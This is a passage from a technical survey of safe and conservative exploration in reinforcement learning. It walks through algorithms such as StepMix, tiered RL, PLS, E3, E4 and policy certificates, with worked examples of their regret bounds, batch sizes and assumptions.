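Garcelon and colleagues considered stricter requirements, but one that compared the rewards actually received would be impossible to satisfy, because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck. In tasks that never restart, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget, because exploration may have left the learner in a state from which the baseline also does badly. Restarting the task removes this problem.

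For tasks with episodes, the number of baseline episodes provably grows only with the logarithm of the total number of steps. Over a long run, the regret therefore grows at the same rate as without the constraint. For tasks without restarts, the regret also keeps its usual square-root growth, but the time spent on the baseline can grow as the square root of the total time. The proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, which excludes traps.

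The version without restarts was tested on a simulated warehouse that holds up to six items, where a manager decides each month how many to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per month on average and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, the conservative learner never broke the constraint, while the standard algorithm UCRL2 broke it often in the first 15,000 steps, especially when the constraint allowed only a small loss relative to the baseline. The conservative learner first followed the baseline, then alternated between the baseline and its own policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. In these runs it re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data, which improves the budget estimate, but the regret proof does not cover this step.

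### Keeping every policy above a threshold

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, replace the running total with a limit on each policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode must have an expected reward of at least γ, a threshold below the baseline's value. The learner cannot use good results from earlier episodes to offset a bad policy, so it has to control the risk within each episode.

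The StepMix algorithm does this by following the baseline for part of the episode. For a task with H steps, it considers H + 1 candidate policies. Each follows the baseline for a different number of steps, from 0 to H, and then switches to the optimistic policy. StepMix uses the data collected so far to compute a lower bound on each candidate's value over the whole task.

Suppose that H = 3 and γ = 2.0, with these lower bounds:

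| Steps on the baseline | Lower bound on value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 1.6 |

The boldest candidate that meets the threshold follows the baseline for one step. The next bolder one, which never follows it, does not. These two differ only at the first step, so StepMix mixes them there. It takes the optimistic action with probability

(2.1 − 2.0) / (2.1 − 1.6) = 0.2

and the baseline action otherwise, then follows the optimistic policy for the last two steps. The lower bound for the mixture is 0.8 × 2.1 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 2.0, exactly the threshold. If even the lower bound for the baseline is below γ because data are scarce, the learner runs the baseline.

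StepMix thus starts exploring at the end of the episode and works backward, while Huang and colleagues' learner starts at the beginning and works forward. The directions differ because Huang and colleagues' guarantee for the first h steps can ignore later steps, whereas StepMix's guarantee must cover the whole task. By starting each episode with the baseline, StepMix reaches states that the baseline usually reaches, for which it soon has data. A learner that explored first and then switched to the baseline might have to rely on it to recover from states the baseline had never reached.

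Li and colleagues also propose EpsMix, which draws one policy for the whole episode, as Algorithm 7 does, but computes the probability from the data instead of using a fixed α. With a lower bound of 2.4 for the baseline and 1.6 for the optimistic policy, EpsMix explores in half of all episodes, because the average lower bound is then 2.0. It explores more often as the lower bound for the optimistic policy rises. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy drawn for a particular episode may be below the threshold, since the guarantee applies to the average over the draw.

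The regret of both algorithms over K episodes is at most, ignoring constants and logarithms,

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SA·Δ₀·(1/κ² + S/κ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Δ₀ is how far the baseline falls short of the best policy, and κ is the difference between the baseline's value and γ. The first term is the best possible rate without any constraint. The last is the price of caution, and it does not grow with K. It does grow quickly as the threshold approaches the baseline: when κ is small, halving it can quadruple the price.

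Li and colleagues call this near-optimal because an earlier lower bound, H³SA·Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)), has a similar form even under the looser constraint on the running total. But when Δ₀ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the 1/κ² term in their upper bound is still 11 times the lower bound.

If the organisation has only records from an unknown policy, the learner can first derive a baseline from them. The theorem for this case requires about H⁵SA/κ̄² recorded episodes, where κ̄ is half the difference between the unknown policy's value and γ. In the matching experiment, H was 3, S and A were 5, and γ was 2.2. No policy's value can exceed 3, so κ̄ is at most 0.4 and the formula gives at least 38,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. StepMix and EpsMix did well with far fewer recorded episodes, 5,000 and 8,000.

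With a known baseline, both algorithms reached the optimal policy over ten trials without breaking the constraint, while a standard optimistic algorithm broke it in the early episodes. A higher threshold delayed both algorithms, and a better baseline helped them. In another small task, Li and colleagues compared them with DOPE and OptPess-LP, two methods for general safety constraints. DOPE left the baseline sooner but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never left it. These simulated tasks had at most five states and three steps, so the results confirm the theory but don't show how well the method would work on something like medical records.

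Li and colleagues motivate the stricter constraint with the example of a robot that should not damage itself while learning to walk. But the constraint applies to expected reward, so a policy that meets it may still damage the robot in an unlucky episode. It suits large batches better than a constraint on a running total, because each policy must meet it before it is used on anyone. The regret bound, however, is for a learner that updates its policy after every episode, which a hospital cannot do.

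### Letting one group explore for another

In Algorithm 7, chance determines who gets the exploring policy. *Tiered Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) instead assigns policies according to how much risk people are willing to take. One group, such as paid volunteers in a medical trial, gets an optimistic policy. Another, such as patients who prefer proven treatments, gets a pessimistic policy computed from the first group's data.

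In the earlier example with two treatments, the volunteers would get the new treatment and the patients the established one. If the new treatment is better, its pessimistic value rises as results from the volunteers come in, and the patients then switch to it.

Whether the patients gain depends on how much the actions differ in value. Huang, Zhao and colleagues prove that for any large number of episodes K, there is a task in which the patients' regret is at least of order √(H³SAK), the same worst-case order as if they had explored themselves. This holds even if the volunteers' policy sacrifices reward to gather the best possible data.

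The patients do gain if every suboptimal action is worse than the best by at least some fixed gap. Their total regret then stays below a constant however many episodes follow, whereas for any ordinary learner it keeps growing with the logarithm of K. In one-step tasks with A treatments, where all but the best are worse by the same gap, this bound is about A divided by the gap, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. For four treatments and a gap of 0.1, that gives 40. In longer tasks the bound grows as one over the square of the gap, so a gap ten times smaller allows a hundred times as much regret.

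In the proof, data on the best actions accumulate quickly because a volunteers' policy with low regret must choose those actions most of the time. A pessimistic learner stops choosing a worse action once it has enough data on a better one. Until then it may choose badly, so the first patients are not fully protected.

The volunteers bear the losses from exploration, but these are no larger than under an ordinary learner, because the volunteers' policy keeps near-optimal regret. Huang, Zhao and colleagues expect the volunteers to receive something in return, such as payment, the satisfaction of contributing, or a free service. A paid volunteer has agreed to a known risk, but the users of a free website may not know that they are testing it for the paying customers, and those who cannot afford to pay have no other option.

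The arrangement also assumes that both groups respond to the actions in the same way. Huang and He (2023), in *Robust Knowledge Transfer in Tiered RL*, drop this assumption but find that they must instead assume that, in the states the volunteers' best policy reaches, the best achievable value for the volunteers is not noticeably lower than that for the patients.

A one-step example shows why. Suppose the best drug for the volunteers is worth 0.6 to both the volunteers and the patients. Under the condition, no other drug can be worth much more than 0.6 to the patients, so the learner can stop looking. Without it, another drug might be worth 0.9 to the patients, and a learner that had stopped would never find out. Huang and He prove that without the condition, no algorithm can guarantee both that the patients' regret stays constant when the groups are identical and that it grows more slowly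 than time in all other cases.

The volunteers' data is useful in a state only if, in addition to the condition, both groups have the same best action there. The volunteers' best value in that state may also exceed the patients' by at most the gap divided by 4(H + 1), which is 0.005 for H = 10 and a gap of 0.22. If trial volunteers are healthier than patients, their best value may well be higher, which satisfies the condition, but a difference above 0.005 rules out the transfer. In such states the learner has to explore on the patients, with near-optimal regret but without the constant bound.

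Using several exploring groups can help, because each group may resemble the patients in different states. Combining what the learner learns from W groups adds a factor of log W to the regret. In robotics, the exploring group can consist of cheap robots or simulators, so the risk falls on equipment instead of people.

### Learning from records, then tuning two numbers

Exploration is less risky if the learner has little left to learn when it starts acting. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) presents Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), which does most of its learning from recorded episodes and then adjusts only two numbers while acting.

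Each recorded episode has a total reward and a total safety cost. PLS trains a neural network to predict which actions were taken in episodes with given totals. The user can request, say, a reward of 300 and a safety cost of 15, and the network picks actions typical of such episodes. The network is a constrained decision transformer, which uses the same architecture as language models.

The totals achieved may differ from those requested. In tests by Wachi and colleagues, some trained networks exceeded the requested cost, some stayed far below it, and some did one or the other depending on the request. They prove, under assumptions that include nearly deterministic dynamics, that the difference consists of a small bias and a smooth random part that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes. Because the random part is smooth, a result at one setting helps predict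 results at nearby settings.

PLS therefore treats the requested reward and cost as two adjustable parameters. It starts from a cautious setting known to be safe, measures the actual reward and cost, and fits a Gaussian process to the results. It then extends the set of safe settings by the same rule that Murali and colleagues' rover uses to extend its set of safe cells. When further tests would add little to this set, PLS searches it for the setting with the highest reward.

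With high probability, every setting that PLS tries has an expected cost within the limit. Each policy therefore has its safety guarantee before it runs, unlike the policies in Algorithm 1. The search is also short because it covers only two dimensions.

Wachi and colleagues tested PLS on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 20, averaging over five runs. It was the only one of seven methods to keep its average cost within the limit in every task, and in seven tasks it earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. The table compares PLS with the same kind of network with fixed settings that request the highest recorded reward and a cost equal to the limit. Costs in the table are scaled so that 1 is the limit, and rewards so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest totals in the records.

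| Task | Fixed settings: reward | Fixed settings: cost | PLS: reward | PLS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, circle | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Drone, circle | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Car, circle | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Drone, run | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Hopper, velocity | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

Tuning the two numbers brought the ant's cost from more than twice the limit to well below it, with a small loss of reward. For the hopper, the fixed settings were too cautious, and PLS got more reward by letting the cost rise closer to the limit.

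Wachi and colleagues caution that a few unsafe deployments may still occur, because the guarantee is probabilistic and the Gaussian process may not fit the real costs well. They also note that near-optimal settings may not give a near-optimal policy. PLS finds nearly the best setting of the two dials, but no setting is likely to produce a much better treatment if the records contain no trace of one.

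## What the guarantee requires and what it costs

Huang and colleagues' certificates require strict assumptions about the task and batches far larger than the 10,000 episodes in the earlier examples.

### Assumptions about the task

Every episode must start afresh, from the same mix of starting states. The learner keeps returning to early layers to fill gaps in its data, which it cannot do in a task that runs only once. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the episodes in a batch to be independent. The mix of starting states matters because ε-optimality is defined by the average shortfall across them. Suppose a certified policy is optimal for 90% of patients and falls 1 short of the optimal return for the other 10%, an average shortfall of 0.1. If that second group grows to half of all patients, the average shortfall rises to 0.5, even though the policy and the patients' responses haven't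 changed.

The rewards and transition probabilities must be linear in features that the learner knows. If the features leave out something important, a certificate can be false and the data will not show it. Suppose a new drug cures 90% of patients without a certain gene and none of the one in five who carry it, while an older drug cures 60% of both groups. The gene is in the patients' records but not in the features. The learner finds that the new drug cures 72% overall and certifies a policy that gives it to everybody. The best policy gives carriers the older drug and cures 84%. More data will not close this gap of 0.12, and measuring the policy's actual reward will not expose it, because both only confirm the 72%.

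The environment must also respond the same way in every deployment, though it may differ from layer to layer. The learner pools all its data, so if an antibiotic cures 80% of patients in nine batches and then, as resistance spreads, 40% in the tenth, the pooled estimate is still 76%. The bonus is as small as if nothing had changed, so the learner still prefers this antibiotic to a drug that cures 60%. The drop would show in the measured reward, which in the tenth batch was half what the plan predicted, but not in Δ. A programme that may last more than eight years is likely to run into such changes.

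Rewards must lie in a known range, since otherwise rare events could dominate the average. A catastrophe that reduces the reward by a million and occurs once in a million episodes lowers the average reward by 1, yet a batch of 10,000 episodes has only a 1% chance of containing one.

The proof also requires β, the scale of the bonuses, to be large enough, but Huang and colleagues do not specify the constant in its formula. An organisation that wanted to rely on a certificate would have to work out the constant from the proof. If it chose too low a value, the planned values might no longer be overestimates and the proof would not apply. The learner would need more data to pass the test if the value were too high.

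### How large the batches must be

Algorithm 1 takes at most c·dH + 1 deployments, and a larger c permits smaller batches. The batch size that Huang and colleagues require is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

N ≈ ( H^(4c+1) · d^(3c) / ε^(2c) )^(1/(c−1)).

For c = 2 this is H⁹d⁶/ε⁴. With H = 10, d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives the following figures.

| c | Most deployments | Episodes per deployment | Episodes in total |
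|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3 | 151 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 6 | 301 | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 5,001 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 7.7 × 10¹¹ |

Without the logarithmic factors, the batch for c = 6 is about as large as the world's population. For δ = 0.05, those factors multiply the batch by 200 for c = 6 and by about 7,000 for c = 2.

A hospital group with 10,000 patients a month could build up a large batch by running the same policy month after month, as Huang and colleagues suggest. At c = 6, a single deployment would then last about 69,000 years. They point out that this is wasteful, because the learner ignores what it has learned until the batch is complete. They leave open how many deployments a learner needs when the batch size is capped, and whether the trade-off between c and N is exact.

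These figures are worst-case limits, and most of the episodes are there to limit the number of deployments. A batch of about d²H⁴/ε² episodes is enough for the certificates to be true, which is 2.5 × 10⁷ in this example, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With even smaller batches, the learner can add the larger sampling error to Δ and report a weaker bound, which is valid as long as β is large enough, but there is then no guarantee of when a useful certificate will arrive.

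Many of the episodes are needed because the batches are equal and fixed in advance. Huang and colleagues calculate that an earlier algorithm, which uses the data to decide when to change its policy, needs about d³H⁴/ε² episodes and dH·log(dH/ε) policy changes. In the example, this is 1.3 × 10⁸ episodes and about 310 changes. That is close to the number of policies for c = 6, with 20,000 times fewer episodes. But the earlier algorithm gives no certificates while it runs, and its final guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those it has run.

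### Why the certified horizon cannot grow much faster

To show how many deployments any learner needs, Huang and colleagues construct a tree-shaped task in which only one branch continues at each layer. Every layer has d ordinary states. One is a junction, from which d actions lead to the d states of the next layer. The others are dead ends, where the learner has no further choices and receives a final reward of 1 with probability one half. At one dead end in the whole tree, that probability is higher by ε, and an ε-optimal learner has to find that dead end.

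Suppose first that the learner may only run deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. Even if it knows where all the junctions are, it has (d − 1)(H − 1) dead ends to check. A deterministic policy follows the same route in every episode, so a deployment tests only one dead end, however large the batch. Any such learner fails with probability at least 1/10 unless it makes more than (d − 1)(H − 1)/2 deployments, which is 18 for d = 5 and H = 10. The tree with these values has 11 features and 11 layers, so Algorithm 1 with c = 2 may take up to 243 deployments. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of features times the number of layers.

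A learner that randomises can test all the dead ends at a junction in one deployment. To make the task hard for it too, Huang and colleagues hide the junctions. The learner then has no better option at an unfamiliar junction than to spread its episodes over all d actions, only one of which leads on. With d = 5, about 2,000 of 10,000 episodes reach the next junction, 400 the one after that, and only about three the fifth. To get much further, the learner needs a new deployment that sends everyone straight to the last junction it has found. Each deployment therefore adds roughly log_d(N) layers. The theorem states that the learner fails with probability at least 1/(2e), or about 18%, unless it makes more than

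(H − 2) / (2⌈log_d(NH)⌉)

deployments, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a task with 1,000 steps and d = 5, this comes to at least 46 deployments with batches of 10,000 and at least 18 with batches of 10¹⁷.

For H = 10, the formula gives less than one deployment, so it rules nothing out. A ten-step tree with five actions at each junction has only about ten million routes, and a large batch of random episodes covers them all. In other short tasks too, a learner could pick every action at random in one huge deployment and then evaluate each policy from the episodes that match it. With five actions and ten steps, estimating the value of one policy to within 0.1 would take roughly H²·5^H/ε², or 10¹¹ episodes, and comparing many policies would take somewhat more. Algorithm 1 requires far more episodes, 10¹⁷ for c = 2. But the number needed with random actions grows exponentially with the horizon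 and reaches about 10²⁶ for 30 steps, whereas Algorithm 1's batch is then about 3 × 10²¹. Huang and colleagues exclude such methods by requiring N to grow only polynomially.

The same limits apply to every intermediate certificate, because a problem truncated at step h is itself an h-step task. With deterministic policies, no learner can guarantee a certificate for h steps in fewer than about d·h deployments, so Algorithm 1's schedule of c·d·h + 1 is optimal up to a constant factor. With randomised policies, the certified horizon may grow by several layers per deployment, but larger batches help little. In the tree with d = 5, multiplying the batch by five adds only about one layer per deployment.

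Assuming that the environment works the same way at every step lowers these limits only partly. They become proportional to d for deterministic policies and, up to logarithmic factors, to the smaller of d and H for other policies. Huang and colleagues give the example of Breakout, a video game whose rules never change, but in which a player cannot see a nearly cleared wall without first knocking out most of the bricks.

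### One deployment per layer

Algorithm 2 nearly reaches the limit for randomised policies. In Algorithm 1, every episode in a deployment follows the same rule, and together they may explore only one direction of the feature space. Algorithm 2 prepares a set of policies that together cover the new layer and runs them as a mixture, so it needs one deployment per layer, or H in total.

The learner must choose these policies before it has deliberately explored layer h. It can do so because its data on layer h − 1 include the states each episode reached next, at layer h, and it knows the features of every action in those states. For each layer h, the learner proceeds as follows.

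1. Take any policy and estimate how its visits would spread over the features at layer h.
2. Add this estimate to a running total.
3. Use the earlier data to find the policy that would reach the features with the least coverage in the total.
4. Put that policy on the list and repeat from step 1 with it, until no policy can reach much that the list leaves uncovered.
5. Run a mixture for N episodes, drawing one policy from the list for each episode and following it to the end.

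In step 1, the learner estimates the covariance matrix E[φφᵀ] at layer h. The entry in row i and column j is the expected product of features i and j under the policy. This is the policy's value if that product is the only reward, so the learner can estimate it by least squares, as it does other values. Five features require 15 estimates per policy, because the matrix is symmetric. In the tabular case, the matrix is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the probabilities that the policy visits each state-action pair.

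Suppose a layer has three pairs, each of which some policy is certain to reach. The running total starts at 2 for every pair. The learner first chooses a policy that reaches the first pair, which makes the totals 3, 2 and 2, so it next chooses one that reaches the second pair, and then one that reaches the third. It repeats this cycle, without running any episodes, until every total is 64. The mixture then sends about a third of the batch to each pair.

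Where the learner stops depends on the reachability coefficient ν. For each layer, it is

νₕ = min over unit vectors θ of ( max over policies π of √( E[ (φᵀθ)² ] ) ), following π,

and ν is the smallest νₕ. In words, one picks the direction of the feature space that is hardest to reach and asks how strongly the best policy for that purpose can reach it. In a table, ν² is at most the highest probability with which any policy can reach the most remote pair. In the example with three pairs, ν² is 1/3, because the hardest direction combines all three pairs equally and a policy reaches only one of them per episode. The learner stops when the remaining uncertainty is at most 3ν²/8, which is 1/8 here. This happens at a total of 64 because the uncertainty of a pair is one over the square root of its total.

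Huang and colleagues need this coefficient because the estimates contain errors. If the error is larger than the probability of reaching a pair, the learner cannot determine whether its list covers that pair. When ν is above zero, sufficiently accurate data on the earlier layers can make the error small enough to check coverage. If no policy can reach a particular direction, ν is zero and no batch is large enough. The learner must also be given ν, or a lower bound on it, to determine when to stop, whereas Algorithm 1 requires neither.

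Theorem E.9 gives the batch size, ignoring constants and logarithms, as

N ≈ H⁴d³/(ε²ν²) + H²d⁷/ν¹⁴.

Halving ν multiplies the last term by 16,384. For H = 10, d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the two terms are as follows.

| ν² | Term with ε | Term with ν¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁶ |
| 0.2 | 6.3 × 10⁸ | 6.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 7.8 × 10²⁰ |

The middle row applies to a table with five pairs per layer if, for each pair, some policy is certain to reach it. The ten deployments then take about 6 × 10¹² episodes in total. This is roughly twice as many episodes as Algorithm 1 takes with c = 6, but Algorithm 1 may take 301 deployments. If even the policy that reaches the most remote pair most often does so in only 1% of episodes, the bottom row is the best case.

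The guarantee at every stage survives, and each deployment brings a new certificate.

### Removing the dependence on reachability

Huang and colleagues conjectured that a dependence on reachability was unavoidable. Later algorithms first reduced it and then removed it.

The learner in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* also runs one mixture per layer, but chooses it with a method from the statistics of experimental design. For any set of policies that can together reach every direction, some mixture of them satisfies

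E[ φᵀM⁻¹φ ] ≤ d, following any policy in the set,

where M is the covariance matrix of the mixture. With five pairs that the learner can reach at will, the even mixture gives each pair a weight of 0.2, and the expression equals 1/0.2 = 5, which is d. This single mixture therefore limits the uncertainty of every policy in the set at once.

The algorithm needs about d²H⁵/ε² episodes in total, or 2.5 × 10⁸ in the example, and this formula contains no reachability coefficient. But the result holds only for small ε, and how small depends on λ*, a measure of reachability. In the table with five pairs, λ* is 0.2 and ε must be below about 0.0009 divided by an unspecified constant. For larger ε, the bound has an additional term, d⁹H³/λ*⁴, which is 1.2 × 10¹² here. At ε = 0.1 the algorithm therefore needs about a fifth as many episodes as Algorithm 2, and its advantage becomes large only at much higher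 accuracy. The learner does not use λ*, but an organisation that does not know λ* cannot tell whether its ε is small enough for the guarantee.

Computation is another obstacle. The learner searches for the best mixture over a finite set of candidate policies, and the number of candidates per layer grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d²), which is 10²⁵ for d = 5 and ε = 0.1. The paper suggests gradient-based search as a possible shortcut but does not prove that it works.

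The main theorem covers only the whole task, but its proof also gives a guarantee at every stage. The proof goes layer by layer and shows that after h deployments, little uncertainty remains in the first h layers for any candidate policy. Setting all later rewards to zero gives a valid reward function, so the learner can estimate each candidate's value over the first h steps to within ε/3. At least one candidate is within ε/3 of the best possible value. The candidate with the highest estimate is at most 2ε/3 worse than that one, so it is ε-optimal up to step h.

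Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) disproved the conjecture in *Deployment Efficient Reward-Free Exploration with Linear Function Approximation*. Their learner runs at most H exploration policies and needs a number of episodes that is polynomial in d and H and independent of reachability. It uses the data to remove certain state-action pairs, then evaluates and optimises policies in the remaining problem, which they call truncated although no time steps are removed.

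*From Generative to Episodic* (Hopkins, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why removing hard-to-reach states loses little reward in the tabular case. With S states and H steps per episode, the learner ignores every state that no policy can reach with probability ε/(SH²) or more. An episode that enters such a state loses at most H, so the total loss over all states and steps is at most S × H × ε/(SH²) × H = ε. For S = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the learner can ignore any state that no policy can reach with probability 1/10,000 or more.

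This calculation assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If an ignored state carries a harm of 10,000, entering it once in 20,000 episodes causes an average loss of 0.5 per episode, five times the permitted error. Organisations that worry about rare disasters would have to scale the rewards to include them, which lowers the threshold and raises the number of episodes.

Zhang and colleagues' result concerns exploration of the whole task. It also yields a certificate after each deployment only if the pairs removed by then are negligible for the first h steps and the remaining data cover those steps.

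### Problems that are not linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in the features. A weaker condition, linear Bellman completeness, requires this only for functions that are the maximum over actions of some linear function. It covers more problems, including the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering.

Algorithm 1 does not extend to this wider class. Its planned values contain exploration bonuses, which are square roots of quadratic expressions and not linear in the features. In a linear MDP, the prediction one layer earlier is linear even with these bonuses. Under the weaker condition it may not be, and then no choice of weights fits the planned values correctly. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) adds that the other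 established approach, which tracks every value function compatible with the data, takes too much computation.

Their own algorithm avoids bonuses by separating exploration from planning. It first goes through the layers in order and, for each one, finds a small set of policies whose features span those of all other policies. If three policies produce the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), data from them are enough to predict the value of any fourth policy. Planning starts once the learner has such a set for every layer. The number of episodes and the computing time are both polynomial in d, H and 1/ε. The algorithm requires that the same action in the same state always lead to the same next state, although the starting state and the rewards may be random. Mhammedi and colleagues mention simulators, games and robots with known physics as examples, but patients and pupils do not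 meet this requirement.

Mhammedi and colleagues set out to prove a guarantee about the final policy. An organisation could still get a guarantee for the first h steps by treating them as a separate task, since all the assumptions still hold when the later steps are removed.

Running another method separately on each truncated problem also gives guarantees for intermediate policies, provided the method's assumptions still hold in those problems, but it takes more deployments. If a task with h steps requires up to 10h + 1 deployments, as with Algorithm 1 for c = 2 and d = 5, separate runs for h = 1 to 10 take up to 560 in total. Algorithm 1 provides all ten guarantees within 101 deployments because each stage reuses data from earlier stages.

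### Systems built on neural networks

Most current reinforcement-learning systems use neural networks and meet only some of the conditions. Restarts and bounded rewards are common, for example in games and simulators, which usually have fixed dynamics too. The main difficulty is the requirement that features be known in advance, because a neural network learns its features during training. Huang and colleagues remark that their core idea extends to more general ways of representing values, but their theorems cover only linear MDPs.

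One could freeze a trained network and use the outputs of its last hidden layer as φ. The transition probabilities would then have to be linear in those outputs, which ordinary training does not ensure. There would also be many features. With 512 features, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and c = 6, Algorithm 1 may need 30,721 deployments of about 10¹⁷ episodes each. Algorithm 2 would need ten deployments, but each would require about 10²¹ episodes even with ν = 1.

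If the network keeps learning, the bonuses lose their meaning, because the matrix Λ adds up features from all earlier episodes and each update changes the features of a given state and action. The learner could recompute the old features, but the proof assumes that φ is fixed from the start. Disagreement among several networks, which Wendl and colleagues use to measure uncertainty, could replace the bonus. It would give a number similar to Δ, but without a proof that the number bounds the shortfall.

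Training over a growing horizon, as Wu and colleagues do with neural controllers, does not depend on these assumptions. But their certificates cover safety, not reward.

An organisation that trains a neural network this way can still measure the value of each intermediate policy on a batch of fresh episodes, but not how far the policy is from the best one. Measuring the value requires independent episodes, bounded rewards and a stable environment, but it does not require linearity.

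## Other ways to certify a policy before learning ends

Huang and colleagues' certificates leave out the late steps of a task because the learner has little data on them. But how much data the learner has may depend more on the state than on the time step. A hospital may have plenty of data on the usual course of an illness, from the first visit to the last, but almost none on a rare complication that can occur at any visit. An older method handles this by covering the full length of the task and leaving out the unfamiliar states.

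### Merging all unfamiliar states into one

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) presented the Explicit Explore or Exploit (E3) algorithm. A state becomes known once the learner has tried every action there often enough to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities accurately. In any other state, the learner picks the action it has tried least there, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering.

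The learner plans in a reduced problem that keeps the known states and replaces all others with a single absorbing state that gives no reward. Since rewards are never negative, a plan collects at least as much reward in the real task as in the reduced problem, apart from estimation errors.

Whenever the learner is in a known state, it can compute two plans for the next T steps. The exploitation plan earns the most reward in the reduced problem. The exploration plan has the best chance of reaching the absorbing state, which in the real task means reaching some unknown state. Let G be the most that any plan can earn in T steps. Kearns and Singh prove that, for any α, at least one of the following is true:

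- The exploitation plan is within α of the best T-step plan for the full problem.
- The exploration plan reaches an unknown state within T steps with probability at least α/G.

This follows from splitting the best plan's expected reward in the full problem into what it earns in runs that stay among the known states and what it earns in runs that leave them. The reduced problem includes all of the first part. If the exploitation plan is more than α worse than the best plan, the runs that leave must therefore contribute more than α. A single run earns at most G, so these runs must have a total probability above α/G. The exploration plan reaches an unknown state at least as often as the best plan does, so it also does so with probability above α/G.

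With T = 10 and rewards of at most 1, G is 10. If no plan has a 5% chance of reaching an unknown state within ten steps, the exploitation plan is within 0.5 of the best. E3 reserves half of the permitted error for inaccurate estimates, so for ε = 0.5 it explores whenever some plan has more than a 2.5% chance of reaching an unknown state within ten steps.

The learner computes this chance from its own estimates, so it can certify the exploitation plan without knowing the best achievable value or trying the plan out. But the test makes the learner explore every state it has a reasonable chance of reaching, even if its current plan is already near-optimal. Kearns and Singh suggest a less thorough variant that explores with a probability that falls over time, for example 1/t after t actions.

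Exploration must end, because each state becomes known after a limited number of visits. That number grows as (NTG/ε)⁴ for each action, where N is the number of states. With N = 10, T = 10, G = 10 and ε = 0.5, this is 1.6 × 10¹³ trials of each action in each state, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kearns and Singh made no serious attempt to reduce this number and expected a practical version to do much better.

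R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, needs only one plan. It gives the absorbing state the highest possible reward instead of zero. The best plan in this optimistic problem either has a good chance of reaching an unknown state or is already near-optimal. Huang and colleagues' exploration bonuses are a gradual version of this idea, because they shrink with every visit instead of disappearing at a fixed count.

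E3 is meant for tasks that never restart, so its guarantee starts from the learner's current state. When later rewards are discounted, a learner cannot make up for early mistakes, and Kearns and Singh promise only a near-optimal policy from the state in which the algorithm stops. A learner that has entered Kosoy's rewardless state could correctly certify its policy there, because no policy earns anything from that state. In a task with episodes, the learner can apply the same test at the start of each one, so that the certificate covers the whole episode.

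### Adding an escape route

The absorbing state makes plans look less rewarding than they are, which is a cautious error, but it can also make them look less harmful, which is not cautious. Once a plan leaves the known states, the reduced problem counts no further harm, although the plan may do serious damage in the real problem. A truncated problem has the same defect because it omits any harm after the cutoff.

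*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) presents an algorithm, E4, that limits the expected discounted total of a constraint cost and treats unknown states separately. For these states, the learner computes an escape policy that leads back to the known states, assuming that every step incurs the maximum cost and that the transitions are the worst its data allow.

Suppose the learner may incur a cost of at most 10 per visit to unknown states, each step costs at most 1, and escaping costs at most 3 from anywhere. Ignoring discounting, E4 continues its balanced wandering until the cost so far plus the cost of escaping reaches 9, which leaves one step in reserve. The learner therefore starts its escape once its cost so far reaches 6. After returning to the known states, it follows a low-cost policy for a while before exploring again, which keeps the combined cost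 of successive visits within the total budget.

Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget throughout learning. E4 finds a near-optimal policy within the budget after a polynomial number of actions, a bound of the same kind as E3's. Unlike SOOPER, E4 needs no ready-made backup policy for the unfamiliar region, but the learner must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. The learner must also know beforehand that it can return quickly even under the worst transitions it considers possible. These conditions exclude traps, so E4 limits the harm that accumulates in places the learner can leave.

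### A bound on the shortfall before every episode

E3's test gives only a pass or fail, at an accuracy chosen in advance. In *Policy Certificates*, by Dann and colleagues, the learner outputs three things before each episode: the policy it will run, a range for that policy's value, and an upper bound on its shortfall from the optimal value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the range and the bound are correct in every episode.

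A learner could meet this requirement by always announcing a range from 0 to H. The definition therefore also limits either the sum of the announced bounds or the number that exceed any given threshold.

The algorithm for finite tables, ORLC (optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates), works backwards from the last step and computes two values for each action:

- The upper value is the estimated reward plus the predicted upper value of the next state, plus an error margin.
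- The lower value is the estimated reward plus the predicted lower value of the next state, minus an error margin.

The policy picks the action with the highest upper value. No policy can be worth more than the upper value of the starting state, and the chosen policy is worth at least the lower value. The difference between these two values therefore bounds how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one, and the learner outputs this difference as the certificate.

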